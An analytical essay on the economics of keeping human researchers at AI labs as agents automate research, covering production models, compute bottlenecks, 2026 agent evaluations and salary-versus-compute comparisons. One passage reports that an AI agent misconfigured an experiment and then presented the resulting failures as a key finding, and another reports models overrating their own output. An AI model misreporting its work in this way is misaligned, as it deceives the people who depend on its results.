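In the second row, the project improves even though the agents are no better than she was, because she can concentrate. Her own steps also matter more when the other steps go well. Raising the quality of one of her steps by 0.05 adds about 0.02 to the project if she does everything, and 0.04 if agents do three steps at 0.95.

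The fourth row shows why the last steps are harder to automate than the first. Partial automation has raised her standard from 0.80 to 0.91, so replacing her with agents that only match her old standard would now make the project worse.

If she keeps only one step, agents have to be better still to replace her, because with all 40 hours for that step she reaches 0.952, slightly above the agents' 0.95. Once agents beat 0.952, she has nothing to add to this project. Giving her any step would lower its quality, and unlike the researcher in Tadepalli's model, she can't contribute one more unit. So under O-ring production people stay useful for longer but then stop being useful more suddenly. She could still run another project if the lab had chips to spare for it.

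One person who notices that an experiment is set up wrong can save a great deal of agents' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot study that Epoch AI gave to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on how much text the tested models could produce too low, and 22% of the runs never returned an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. More analysis wouldn't have helped, because someone had to notice that the setup was broken.

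### A shortage of experiments

The only compute in Tadepalli's model is inference compute. The model leaves out the compute needed to run experiments, although Tadepalli considers it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If a lab can run only a limited number of experiments, more thinking about them may not help much, whether people or AI do it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments. They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. They estimated from these two changes an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that labs could substitute between compute and researchers' labor fairly easily. A lab short of chips could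 compensate by designing its experiments better and choosing them more carefully.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Some methods work only in large models, so labs may have to test them at close to full size, and full size keeps growing. A lab with ten times the research compute can run no more of these experiments than before if its models also need ten times as much compute to train. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more thinking adds nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

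They reran both versions on different parts of the data:

| Data | Elasticity, counting research compute | Elasticity, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar to the main ones, but the 0.89 is on the other side of 1 from the corresponding main estimate. It is close enough to 1 that the data can't show whether the true value is above or below 1.

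The data are also weak. The headcounts include salespeople and office staff along with researchers. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This weakens the second estimate most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so it is hard to learn from the data what happens when experiments become scarce. Whitfill and Wu say the estimate could be badly wrong. I would treat the two numbers as describing two possible cases, with little evidence about which one labs are in.

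The difference greatly affects the value of a human researcher. We can reuse the earlier formula for machines and fruit pickers, with thinking in place of the machines and experiments in place of the pickers. Suppose we start with one unit of each and multiply the thinking by 100. With an elasticity of 2, the marginal product of thinking falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, so one more thinker is still worth having. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls to 0.0002. If automated researchers supplied all that extra thinking, a human who did the same kind of thinking would add almost nothing.

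Automation makes each human researcher more valuable if the scarce input is work that only people can do. But if experiments are the scarce input, automation produces more ideas than the lab can test, so another person with ideas adds little.

### Choosing the experiments

But when experiments are scarce, the choice of which ones to run matters more. Suppose a lab can run 100 experiments a month, and five of them lead to improvements. An engineer who prepares another 20 adds nothing, because the lab has no chips to run them on. A researcher whose choices raise the number of improvements from five to six adds the same amount as a 20% increase in experiment compute would, if the extra experiments were as good as the rest. If the lab's compute doubles, her choices are worth twice as much, because she applies the same judgment to 200 experiments.

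Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) bears on how much better the choices could be. It reports interviews with five current and former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviews took place in March 2024, when few people had seen an AI agent do useful research, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The interviewers asked the researchers to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much thinking, but its compute for experiments would keep growing only at the usual rate.

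Most of the five named the time and compute needed for experiments as the main limit. One said the lab already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. The five guessed that progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, but they were very uncertain. Even if it became 20 times faster, each unit of thinking would contribute only about a forty-fifth of what it did before. These were guesses about an imaginary company, but they are closer to the low-elasticity case than to the other.

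The interviewees disagreed most about the value of better experiments. Two thought that better design would speed up the experimental part of a project by 10% to 15%, while two others estimated a speedup of 2 to 5 times. One skeptic's gut reaction was that near-perfect design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Another interviewee argued that results are too noisy for anyone to become much better at selecting experiments. But one researcher suspected that a few experiments are vastly more valuable than the rest, so a lab that picked more of those could gain a lot.

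Neither the skeptics' view nor the optimists' implies that a lab needs all of its present staff. If the skeptics are right, AI can't choose much better than a good human, but a lab needs only a few people who choose well. The optimists think judgment is worth a great deal, which would give a lab a strong reason to hand the choice to AI as soon as AI was better at it.

In the interviews, the researchers said that small experiments used little compute and that the main constraint was the time needed to code them. Agents now do much of that coding, so a lab can try far more small ideas than it could in 2024. It now more often needs people to decide which results to believe and which ideas deserve a large run.

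### Research skills that models still lack

Whether human researchers remain valuable thus depends heavily on how well AI can choose experiments and interpret results. Several groups tested this in 2026.

Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks drawn from its own work, ranging from graphic design to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues graded the output by the standards they apply to employees. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

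In November, Epoch AI published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch AI's general capabilities index. On research tasks, they tended to recycle existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also had trouble telling which findings were important, and they rated their own output above better human work. This last weakness may be the strongest reason to keep a human researcher, because it means a lab can't solve the other problems simply by asking the model to review itself.

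Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it, so someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that a model saves 65% of an employee's time. Once a model is good enough at a task, though, automation can follow quickly. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step, but it was still advertising for researchers in October.

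Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't develop frontier models, so its tasks differ from those at an AI lab. Owen and Bye (2026) ran a more direct test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They had agents try to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents hadn't seen the human technique, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Their best attempts achieved 15% of its performance gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. This early version of the test used only one human technique for comparison, so the 15% could change a lot with a different technique.

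*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger trial, in which 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents chose their own projects within topics that people had set, wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. They were good at checking results when they ran the code, and in the first laboratory 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But they produced few new ideas. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) likewise reports that the research was rigorous but that the agents still needed human guidance.

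The best evidence that human researchers no longer add to the work comes from alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, such as deception. Twenty-eight experienced researchers worked on the same problems for up to eight hours each, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results, so human judgment about what to try apparently didn't help the agents on these problems.

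This differs from the 15% result partly because Chen and colleagues compared the agents with what a person can do in a day, while Owen and Bye compared them with a finished piece of published research. The alignment problems also suited trial and error, because public benchmarks scored every attempt and each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. Under those conditions, an agent can try many ideas and keep the best without knowing in advance which it will be. If each attempt used thousands of chips for weeks, the agent would need to know that beforehand. Human judgment should therefore stay useful longest in large experiments and on questions that no benchmark can score.

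Human researchers may not keep their advantage in judging ideas indefinitely. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) collected ratings of AI-generated ideas from 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The ideas were based on the scientists' own papers. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that a suspected effect doesn't exist, although people do this more freely. AI systems' ratings of the ideas agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. The experts weren't neutral, since they favored ideas that resembled their own. But a fairly small model that Evans trained on their ratings learned to predict them up to 27% better than the leading models did, and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

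An AI lab could train a model on its own researchers' decisions in the same way. The lab would also have each experiment's results, so the model could learn which decisions were good as well as which ones the researchers preferred.

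## Salaries compared with compute spending

A researcher can improve an AI lab's work and still cost more than the improvement is worth. Whether she costs too much depends on her pay and on what else the lab could do with the money, where the main alternative is buying compute.

### What three AI companies spent in 2025

Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* compares spending at Anthropic and two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Each spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. In Epoch AI's breakdown, research compute means all the compute that goes into developing models, from small experiments to final training runs. The figures are in millions of dollars, with shares of total expenses in brackets:

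| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference compute | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), with all other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | in the row above | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

MiniMax spent 27 cents on staff for each dollar of compute, and Z.ai spent 38 cents. Epoch AI had no separate figure for Anthropic's staff spending, but it was at most 43 cents per dollar of compute.

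The Chinese figures come from documents that the two companies published before selling shares in Hong Kong. Those for Anthropic come from news reports, partly of its own projections, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. Anthropic has since published accounts for its own share sale. Figures from those accounts, reported in Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* and in Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), imply that it spent about $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion.

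Epoch AI thinks compute was OpenAI's largest expense too, but left the company out because reports of its finances were less clear. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI had $6.7 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, counting stock pay as an expense. OpenAI therefore spent about $19 billion in three months.

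### Anthropic's staff costs in 2026

Anthropic's accounts give more detail on pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) provides the figures for the first half of 2026. Kabir's *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026) provides the staff figure for the third quarter, and Sacra provides the other third-quarter figures.

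| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Staff | $3.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Staff cost per dollar of compute | 35 cents | 17 cents |

Quarterly compute spending more than doubled, while staff costs rose by about 8%. EconoTimes and Kabir may be quoting different lines of the accounts, so the conclusion that staff cost far less than compute is more reliable than the conclusion that the ratio of staff costs to compute spending halved.

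Kabir puts the average cost of an employee at $106,920 a month, or about $1.28 million a year. That matches $1.7 billion for the quarter divided among the company's 5,300 employees at the end of September. If the company was hiring during the quarter, the true average was a little higher. The average also includes sales and office staff, who presumably earn less than researchers.

Pay varies widely around that average. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts annual pay for junior research scientists at about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 for junior researchers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year. The examples below use $1 million, a plausible figure for a researcher at a leading American lab.

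Most of Anthropic's staff costs are stock pay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports a quarterly operating loss of $567 million, but a 15% profit margin excluding stock pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. These figures imply that stock pay was about $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion in staff costs, which leaves roughly $450,000 a year in cash for each employee. A lab that dismisses someone saves her cash pay immediately, but to fund compute with the shares it would have paid her, it would have to sell them to investors.

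The donation charges are larger than the whole $1.7 billion, so they must be a separate item. Counting them as a cost of employing people would more than double the staff figure, to $3.7 billion, or 38 cents per dollar of compute.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose a lab spends $40 billion a year on compute, which is close to Anthropic's rate in the third quarter, and pays a researcher $1 million. Call her salary *w*, the compute spending *C*, and the fraction by which she makes the compute more productive *g*. If compute is worth what the lab pays for it, she covers her salary when

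$$g \ge \frac{w}{C} = \frac{1\ \text{million}}{40\ \text{billion}} = 0.0025\%$$

The lab spends $1 million on compute about every 13 minutes. A researcher who prevents a faulty training run that would have used 1% of the chips for 22 hours saves enough to cover her salary for the year.

The researcher may have no effect on the chips that serve customers, so counting only research compute is fairer. Research made up about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. The same share of $40 billion would be $24 billion. But Anthropic now has far more customers to serve, and the research share may well have fallen, so the table also includes a lower share.

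| Compute counted | Spending per year | Break-even for a $1 million researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all compute, 2023 | $433 million | 0.23% |
| Anthropic, research compute, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 0.024% |
| All compute at $40 billion | $40 billion | 0.0025% |
| Research compute, if 60% of that | $24 billion | 0.0042% |
| Research compute, if 30% of that | $12 billion | 0.0083% |
| Z.ai, research compute, 2025 rate | $366 million | 0.27% |
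| MiniMax, research compute, 2025 rate | $189 million | 0.53% |

The 2023 figure comes from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), by Josh You of Epoch AI. At that growth rate, the break-even figure falls by three-quarters every year if the researcher's salary stays the same. The break-even figure is about 200 times higher at MiniMax than at the $40 billion lab, but a MiniMax researcher paid $150,000 would still need to add only 0.08%.

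Excluding final training runs makes little difference, because they take up a small part of research compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate their share at 10% for OpenAI in 2024, 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Most of the rest goes on work such as running experiments, generating training data and training models the company never releases. Taking 10% off the $24 billion raises the break-even figure from 0.0042% to 0.0046%.

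### Why a low threshold proves little

The calculation shows how much a researcher must contribute to cover her cost, but not whether she contributes that much. Any other expense of $1 million a year, even one unrelated to research, would also break even if it made the lab's compute 0.0025% more productive. A lab that paid a researcher who added nothing would waste $1 million a year, which is easy to overlook beside a $40 billion compute bill but is still a loss to shareholders.

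A researcher can also harm the lab through an equally small effect on its compute. If she makes the compute 0.0025% less productive, perhaps by keeping agents waiting or insisting on a poor experiment, she costs the lab another $1 million on top of her salary. If she wastes 0.1% of the compute, she costs it $40 million.

No lab could measure effects this small, so managers would have to decide without knowing whether a particular researcher's contribution was worth her salary, and a cautious manager might keep everyone. A researcher with a 1 in 400 chance of finding something that makes all the compute 1% more productive has an expected contribution of 0.0025%. But the manager also has to consider the chance that she makes the compute 1% less productive, and whether an automated researcher would have found the same improvement.

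Revenue per employee doesn't settle the question either. EconoTimes puts it at more than $6.6 million at Anthropic over the year to September, about five times what an employee costs. Epoch AI, in *The finances of AI*, gives about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI as of May. These averages would be the same if half the employees produced all the revenue, and cutting the other half would raise them.

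### The opportunity-cost test

A better test compares the researcher with the best other use of her salary. If that is more compute, the lab should keep her when

$$\frac{\text{output she adds}}{\text{her salary}} \ge \frac{\text{output the extra compute adds}}{\text{its price}}$$

Restrepo's result that a person's wage can't exceed the value of the compute it would take to replace her follows the same logic.

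The break-even calculation is a special case of this test. If the lab dismisses the researcher and spends her $1 million on more compute at the price it already pays, it gets 0.0025% more compute. Keeping her is therefore better if she makes the existing compute more than 0.0025% more productive. This threshold changes if the lab can do something better with $1 million than buy a little more of everything, or if extra compute costs more per unit than its existing compute.

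Denain and Wu assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the Nvidia H800, a data-center chip that Chinese labs have used. At $2.50, a researcher's $1 million salary would pay for 400,000 chip-hours, or about 46 chips running for a year. Across the full price range, it would pay for 38 to 76 chips for a year. Newer chips cost more per hour but also do more work.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, which match the H800 in peak speed. Forty-six chips are 0.0027% of that. Epoch AI starts from the electric power of OpenAI's data centers, so its estimate is a useful check on the 0.0025% calculated from spending.

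How much 46 chips can do depends on the size of the experiment. In the alignment research by Chen and colleagues, a training run took about 30 minutes on one chip, so 400,000 chip-hours would be enough for 800,000 runs. The same chip-hours would keep a 10,000-chip experiment going for only 40 hours. If a lab spent the salary of a researcher who helps choose large experiments on chips instead, it would therefore gain only a small fraction of one such experiment. If the researcher runs small tests, the lab would gain more tests than she could read about in a lifetime.

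### The same salary spent on agents

The lab could also spend the $1 million on inference compute for automated researchers. OpenAI's account of its own staff gives enough detail for a rough price. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Even if everyone below the median used nothing, the average was at least

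$$0.4 \times 600 + 0.1 \times 7{,}000 = 940$$

dollars a day. There were 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, so an agent's eight-hour day cost at least $300, or about $38 an hour.

A lab also has to monitor its agents. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. That brings the minimum cost of an agent to about $45 an hour. A researcher who earns $1 million and works 250 eight-hour days costs $500 an hour, or about 11 times as much. That salary would buy at most about 22,000 hours of agents' time.

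Other published costs differ widely:

- Peter Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, ran up a bill of $1.3 million in a month for 100 coding agents. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* works this out as $13,000 per agent per month, or $3,000 with optimization. A $1 million salary would pay for six such agents for a year, or 28 optimized ones.
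- Sacra describes a search of biological data in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens (words or parts of words) in 21 hours. At the list price of Claude Fable 5.1, with Anthropic's hourly fee for hosting agents, that would cost no more than about $12,000. If all the agents ran throughout, they cost about 60 cents an hour each.

An agent-hour can thus cost 60 cents or more than $38, depending mostly on how much the agent reads and writes.

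These are also the prices customers pay. A lab presumably spends less to run agents itself, but when customers are waiting for capacity, it gives up roughly the customer price by using that capacity for its own work. A lab with idle chips at night could run agents on them for little more than the cost of electricity.

Agents also take people's time, which the prices don't include. If each agent-workday needs half an hour of attention from a $500-an-hour researcher, that adds $250 to a cost of about $360. A researcher's workday then costs 6.5 times as much as an agent's, down from 11 times.

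### When the person is worth the money

Tadepalli's model can show when a researcher passes the test against agents. With *L* researchers, *X* units of AI labor and a share α of tasks that AI can do, the marginal product of a person divided by that of one more unit of AI labor is

$$\left(\frac{(1-\alpha)X}{\alpha L}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

as long as people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. The researcher is worth keeping if she costs no more than this many times as much as a unit of AI labor. With σ at 0.61, as before, and 10 units of AI labor per person, the results are:

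| Share of tasks AI can do | Researcher's marginal product | Marginal product of one more unit of AI labor | Most she can cost, in units of AI labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 175 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.08 | 44 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.38 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 1.2 |

Suppose an agent does as much in an hour as a person on the tasks it can do, and a person costs 11 times as much. A researcher then stops being worth her salary when AI can do about 70% of the tasks. That is close to the point where she adds most to the research, but by then agents have become useful too, and they are much cheaper.

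Whether a researcher is worth her salary also depends on how much AI labor the lab has per person. With 100 units of AI labor per researcher, she is worth her salary until AI can do 96% of the tasks, because the lab has so much AI labor that a little more adds almost nothing. OpenAI had 5.7 agent-workdays per human workday in November, which would lower that threshold to 57%. Claude was leading 26% of research work at Anthropic in August. If that approximates the share of tasks AI can do, researchers there would easily be worth their salaries.

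A lab that is past the limit doesn't have to dismiss anyone. When AI can do 90% of the tasks and a person costs 11 times as much as a unit of AI labor, the best ratio is about 39 units per person. A lab with 10 units per person could reach that ratio by dismissing three-quarters of its researchers, or by keeping them all and increasing its AI labor almost fourfold. The second option would cost about $2.6 million a year for each researcher. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much the lab values faster research.

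These limits depend heavily on how much work an agent is assumed to do in an hour. If agents do in one hour what takes a person five, each unit of AI labor costs a fifth as much and people stop being worth their pay sooner. If most agent-hours produce nothing useful, people stay worth their pay for longer. And if experiment compute, which the model leaves out, is the scarce input, the lab may do best to spend a salary on chips for experiments rather than on a person or an agent.

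### When money can't buy chips

The lab may not be able to buy compute with a saved salary at the usual price, which the comparison has assumed so far. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion this year.

Anthropic found more compute at short notice, but it paid extra. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year contracts. Short-term compute accounted for $5 billion of its third-quarter costs, about half of its compute spending. If the extra chips cost twice the usual price, a $1 million salary buys 23 of them instead of 46, and a researcher has to make the lab's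 compute only 0.00125% more productive to be the better buy. If no chips are available at any price, the researcher instead has to be worth $1 million in cash, or more than whatever else the lab would do with the money.

A lack of money doesn't seem to limit Anthropic's compute. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Sacra. In an August case study of Anthropic, listed in *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Cutting staff would also save little compared with Anthropic's compute spending. Its entire staff bill for the third quarter would have paid for 16 days of compute, and the cash part for about six. Compute spending is quadrupling each year, so the quarterly compute bill grows by the size of the entire quarterly staff bill in about six weeks.

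At smaller labs, cutting a large part of the staff could pay for noticeably more experiments. Z.ai's staff cost 39% as much as its research compute in early 2025, and MiniMax's cost 34% as much. MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud providers, which should make it easier to spend the savings on more compute. But *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that American export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to chips, so the savings might buy less compute than the prices suggest.

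Long contracts could also push a lab toward job cuts. Tully reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70%, by value, of seven compute deals worth $630 billion in total. If revenue fell short, Anthropic would still owe most of that money, but it could cut staff within weeks. Some companies, such as Meta, have cut staff while spending more on AI. Job cuts wouldn't solve the problem at Anthropic, though, because it has commitments of $69.8 billion for the 12 months from the end of September, and dismissing every employee would save about $6.8 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, or about $2.4 billion in cash.

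### Keeping the person but withdrawing the chips

A lab may spend much less on a researcher's salary than on the compute she uses. If a lab spends $24 billion a year on research compute and has 2,000 researchers, each has an average of $12 million a year of compute for experiments and agents. How well she uses that compute then matters far more than her salary.

OpenAI's heaviest users of agents already cost more in inference than many researchers earn. At $7,000 a day for 250 days, each costs $1.75 million a year. The median researcher's inference costs $600 a day, or $150,000 a year. Willison (2026) estimates from OpenAI's chart that the median was about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, and guesses that it jumped to $600 in late summer because staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a finding from October that OpenAI researchers' agent spending was doubling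 about every month. That pace probably didn't continue, because the ratio of agent time to human time rose by only 84% between mid-August and November. If it had, the median researcher would have reached $4,800 a day by mid-November, or $1.2 million a year.

Once a researcher controls this much compute, the lab has two decisions to make about her. It can ask whether she or an automated researcher should direct the chips, and separately whether to go on paying her. Suppose automated researchers would get results worth $12 million from her $12 million of compute:

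| Value of the results she gets from the same chips | Her advantage over automated researchers | What pays best for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| $14 million | $2 million | Keep her and leave her the chips |
| $12.4 million | $0.4 million | Give agents the chips, unless her other work is worth at least $0.6 million |
| $10 million | −$2 million | Give agents the chips, and keep her only if her other work is worth at least $1 million |

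In the middle row, she is better than the agents at directing experiments, but not by enough to cover her salary. If she also does other work worth $0.6 million, such as checking results or spotting faulty experiments, the lab should keep her and leave her the chips. In the bottom row, the lab should take the chips away whether or not it keeps her, because leaving them with her for a year would cost it twice her salary.

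Paying a researcher and giving her chips are also different kinds of commitment. If the lab has a long contract for the compute, dismissing her doesn't reduce that bill, and her chips go to someone or something else. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. A lab could move chips from people to agents just as quickly, and the people would still be on the payroll.

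## Why firms are slow to dismiss skilled staff

A lab can reassign a researcher's chips to agents within a week, but it may keep paying her for much longer. Economists use the term labor hoarding for when a firm keeps more staff than its current work requires because dismissing and rehiring people is costly. They developed the idea for factories in recessions, where managers expected demand to return, whereas a lab whose agents have learned to do research may never need as many people again.

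### Evidence from factories

*The Genealogy of the Labor Hoarding Concept* (Biddle, 2014) describes how Thor Hultgren of the National Bureau of Economic Research found that firms in a slump usually cut hours of labor by less than they cut output. Hultgren had data on 99 periods when production fell in some industry and 90 when it rose. Each unit of output took more hours of labor than before in 70 of the 99 declines, and fewer in 83 of the 90 expansions. This contradicted what most economists believed in the first half of the twentieth century, that workers produced more per hour during a recession. They expected firms to dismiss their least productive people first, and the rest to work harder for fear of losing their jobs.

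Hoarding would explain this, but so would the fact that a plant needs some staff however little it makes. In 1985 Jon Fay and James Medoff published a survey that asked managers of manufacturing plants about their most recent recession. It asked how far the hours they paid blue-collar workers for had fallen below normal in the worst quarter, and how far those hours would have fallen if the plant had kept only the labor it technically needed for its output. The typical plant had 8% more labor than it needed. About half of the surplus was doing other useful work, so the plant was hoarding about 4%.

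Fair's *Excess Labor and the Business Cycle* reports that an earlier draft of the survey covered 168 plants and put the last figure at 5%. Fair had estimated excess labor from economy-wide data and got results consistent with the survey's. But the survey relied on managers' judgments of how many people they could have done without. The 4% figure is also small. A lab with 500 researchers that hoarded at that rate would be keeping 20 people it didn't need. However, the survey covered only blue-collar workers, and firms have more reason to hoard people who are expensive to replace.

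### Hiring costs a firm can't get back

Walter Oi's 1962 article on labor as a "quasi-fixed" factor explains why firms are slow to dismiss skilled staff. Oi pointed out that a firm pays a one-time cost for each person it takes on, whereas economists had usually treated labor as something a firm could buy by the hour in any amount. He divides these costs into hiring, such as recruitment, and training, which includes the time that experienced staff spend teaching (quoted in Uneasy Money's *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle*, 2016). The firm pays them up front, as it would for a machine, and hopes to earn the money back over several years.

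Oi (1983), in *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor*, restates the theory in one equation. A firm hires until

$$\text{marginal product} = W + q$$

where *W* is the wage and *q* is the hiring and training cost spread over the time the person is likely to stay. Once the firm has hired her, it has spent that money whatever it does next, so it keeps her as long as her marginal product exceeds *W* alone.

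Suppose a lab spends $600,000 recruiting and training a researcher, pays her $1 million a year and expects her to stay three years. Ignoring interest, *q* is $200,000 a year.

| What she adds in a year | Would the lab hire her now? | Would it dismiss her? |
|---|---|---|
| $1.3 million | Yes | No |
| $1.1 million | No | No |
| $0.9 million | No | Yes, if it expects no recovery |

If automation lowers the value of a researcher's work from $1.3 million to $1.1 million, the lab would have been better off not hiring her, but it would now lose money by dismissing her. While the value is between $1 million and $1.2 million, the lab neither hires nor dismisses anyone, so its research staff shrinks only as people leave. Drago expected firms to respond to AI this way mainly because mass firings look bad. Oi's theory predicts the same response from a firm that doesn't care about its image.

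Oi tested the theory with figures from the start of the Great Depression. Records from the manufacturer International Harvester suggested that better-paid workers cost more to hire and train. If so, firms should have been more reluctant to dismiss them. Oi compared 1928 with 1931 in four industries and found that employment generally fell less in high-wage occupations than in low-wage ones. That fits the theory, but a factory still needs foremen and engineers when its output halves, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from hiring and training costs.

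In 1983 Oi narrowed the theory, concluding that skills specific to one firm matter only in large firms, with a thousand or more employees. Anthropic is well above that size. But Oi was thinking of mass production, where a large firm trains people to fit a rigid production line, and research at an AI lab is very different.

### Skills that only one firm can use

Oi's rule doesn't explain why a firm would keep someone whose work is worth less than her wage. The firm has reason to do so only if the drop in the value of her work is temporary and replacing her would cost money. That cost depends on how much of her training is general and how much is specific to the firm, a distinction drawn by the economist Gary Becker. A researcher who knows how to train large models can use that skill at any lab. She may also know which ideas her own lab has already tried and why an odd piece of its training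 code must not be changed, but that knowledge is worth little elsewhere.

In Becker's account, the firm and the employee share the cost of firm-specific training and the return on it. She earns more than another firm would pay her, so she has a reason to stay, and she produces more than she earns, so the firm has a reason to keep her. When business gets worse, the value of her work can fall some way before it drops below her pay. Workers with only general skills have no such buffer, because their pay already matches the value of their work.

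If the value of her work does fall below her pay, the firm can compare the loss from keeping her with the cost of replacing her later. In the example, a replacement costs $600,000. If her work is worth $600,000 a year, the firm loses $400,000 a year by keeping her, and it makes sense to wait at most 18 months for a recovery. If her work is worth nothing, the limit is about seven months.

AI researchers probably have a smaller buffer than this theory assumes for skilled staff. Rival labs are eager to hire them, so much of what they know must be useful elsewhere, and bidding between labs pushes their pay toward what they produce. But the bidding also makes each replacement expensive. A signing bonus doesn't improve a researcher's skills, but like training costs, it can't be recovered once the lab has paid it.

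Dismissing staff has costs, such as severance pay. *Hiring and Firing* (2001) models a firm that faces these costs and is uncertain about its workers' future productivity. A higher quit rate normally makes a firm less willing to hire and train workers, because it loses its investment when they leave. The paper finds that this effect weakens as firing becomes more expensive relative to hiring, and eventually reverses. This is probably because the firm doesn't have to pay to dismiss someone who quits. A lab that expects to need fewer people may therefore welcome a high quit rate and prefer waiting for resignations to making cuts.

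### A few at a time or all at once

How fast a firm cuts also depends on whether a large round of dismissals costs more per person than a small one. In a 1960 book on planning production, Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani, John Muth and Herbert Simon modeled the cost of changing the size of a workforce as a quadratic function, so the cost can rise with the square of the change. Suppose dismissing *n* researchers at once costs a lab $10,000 × *n*², because handovers fail and the remaining staff can't absorb the work. Dismissing 100 at once then costs $100 million. Ten monthly rounds of ten cost $10 million, plus about $37.5 million in pay for the researchers still waiting to be dismissed, so the total is less than half as much.

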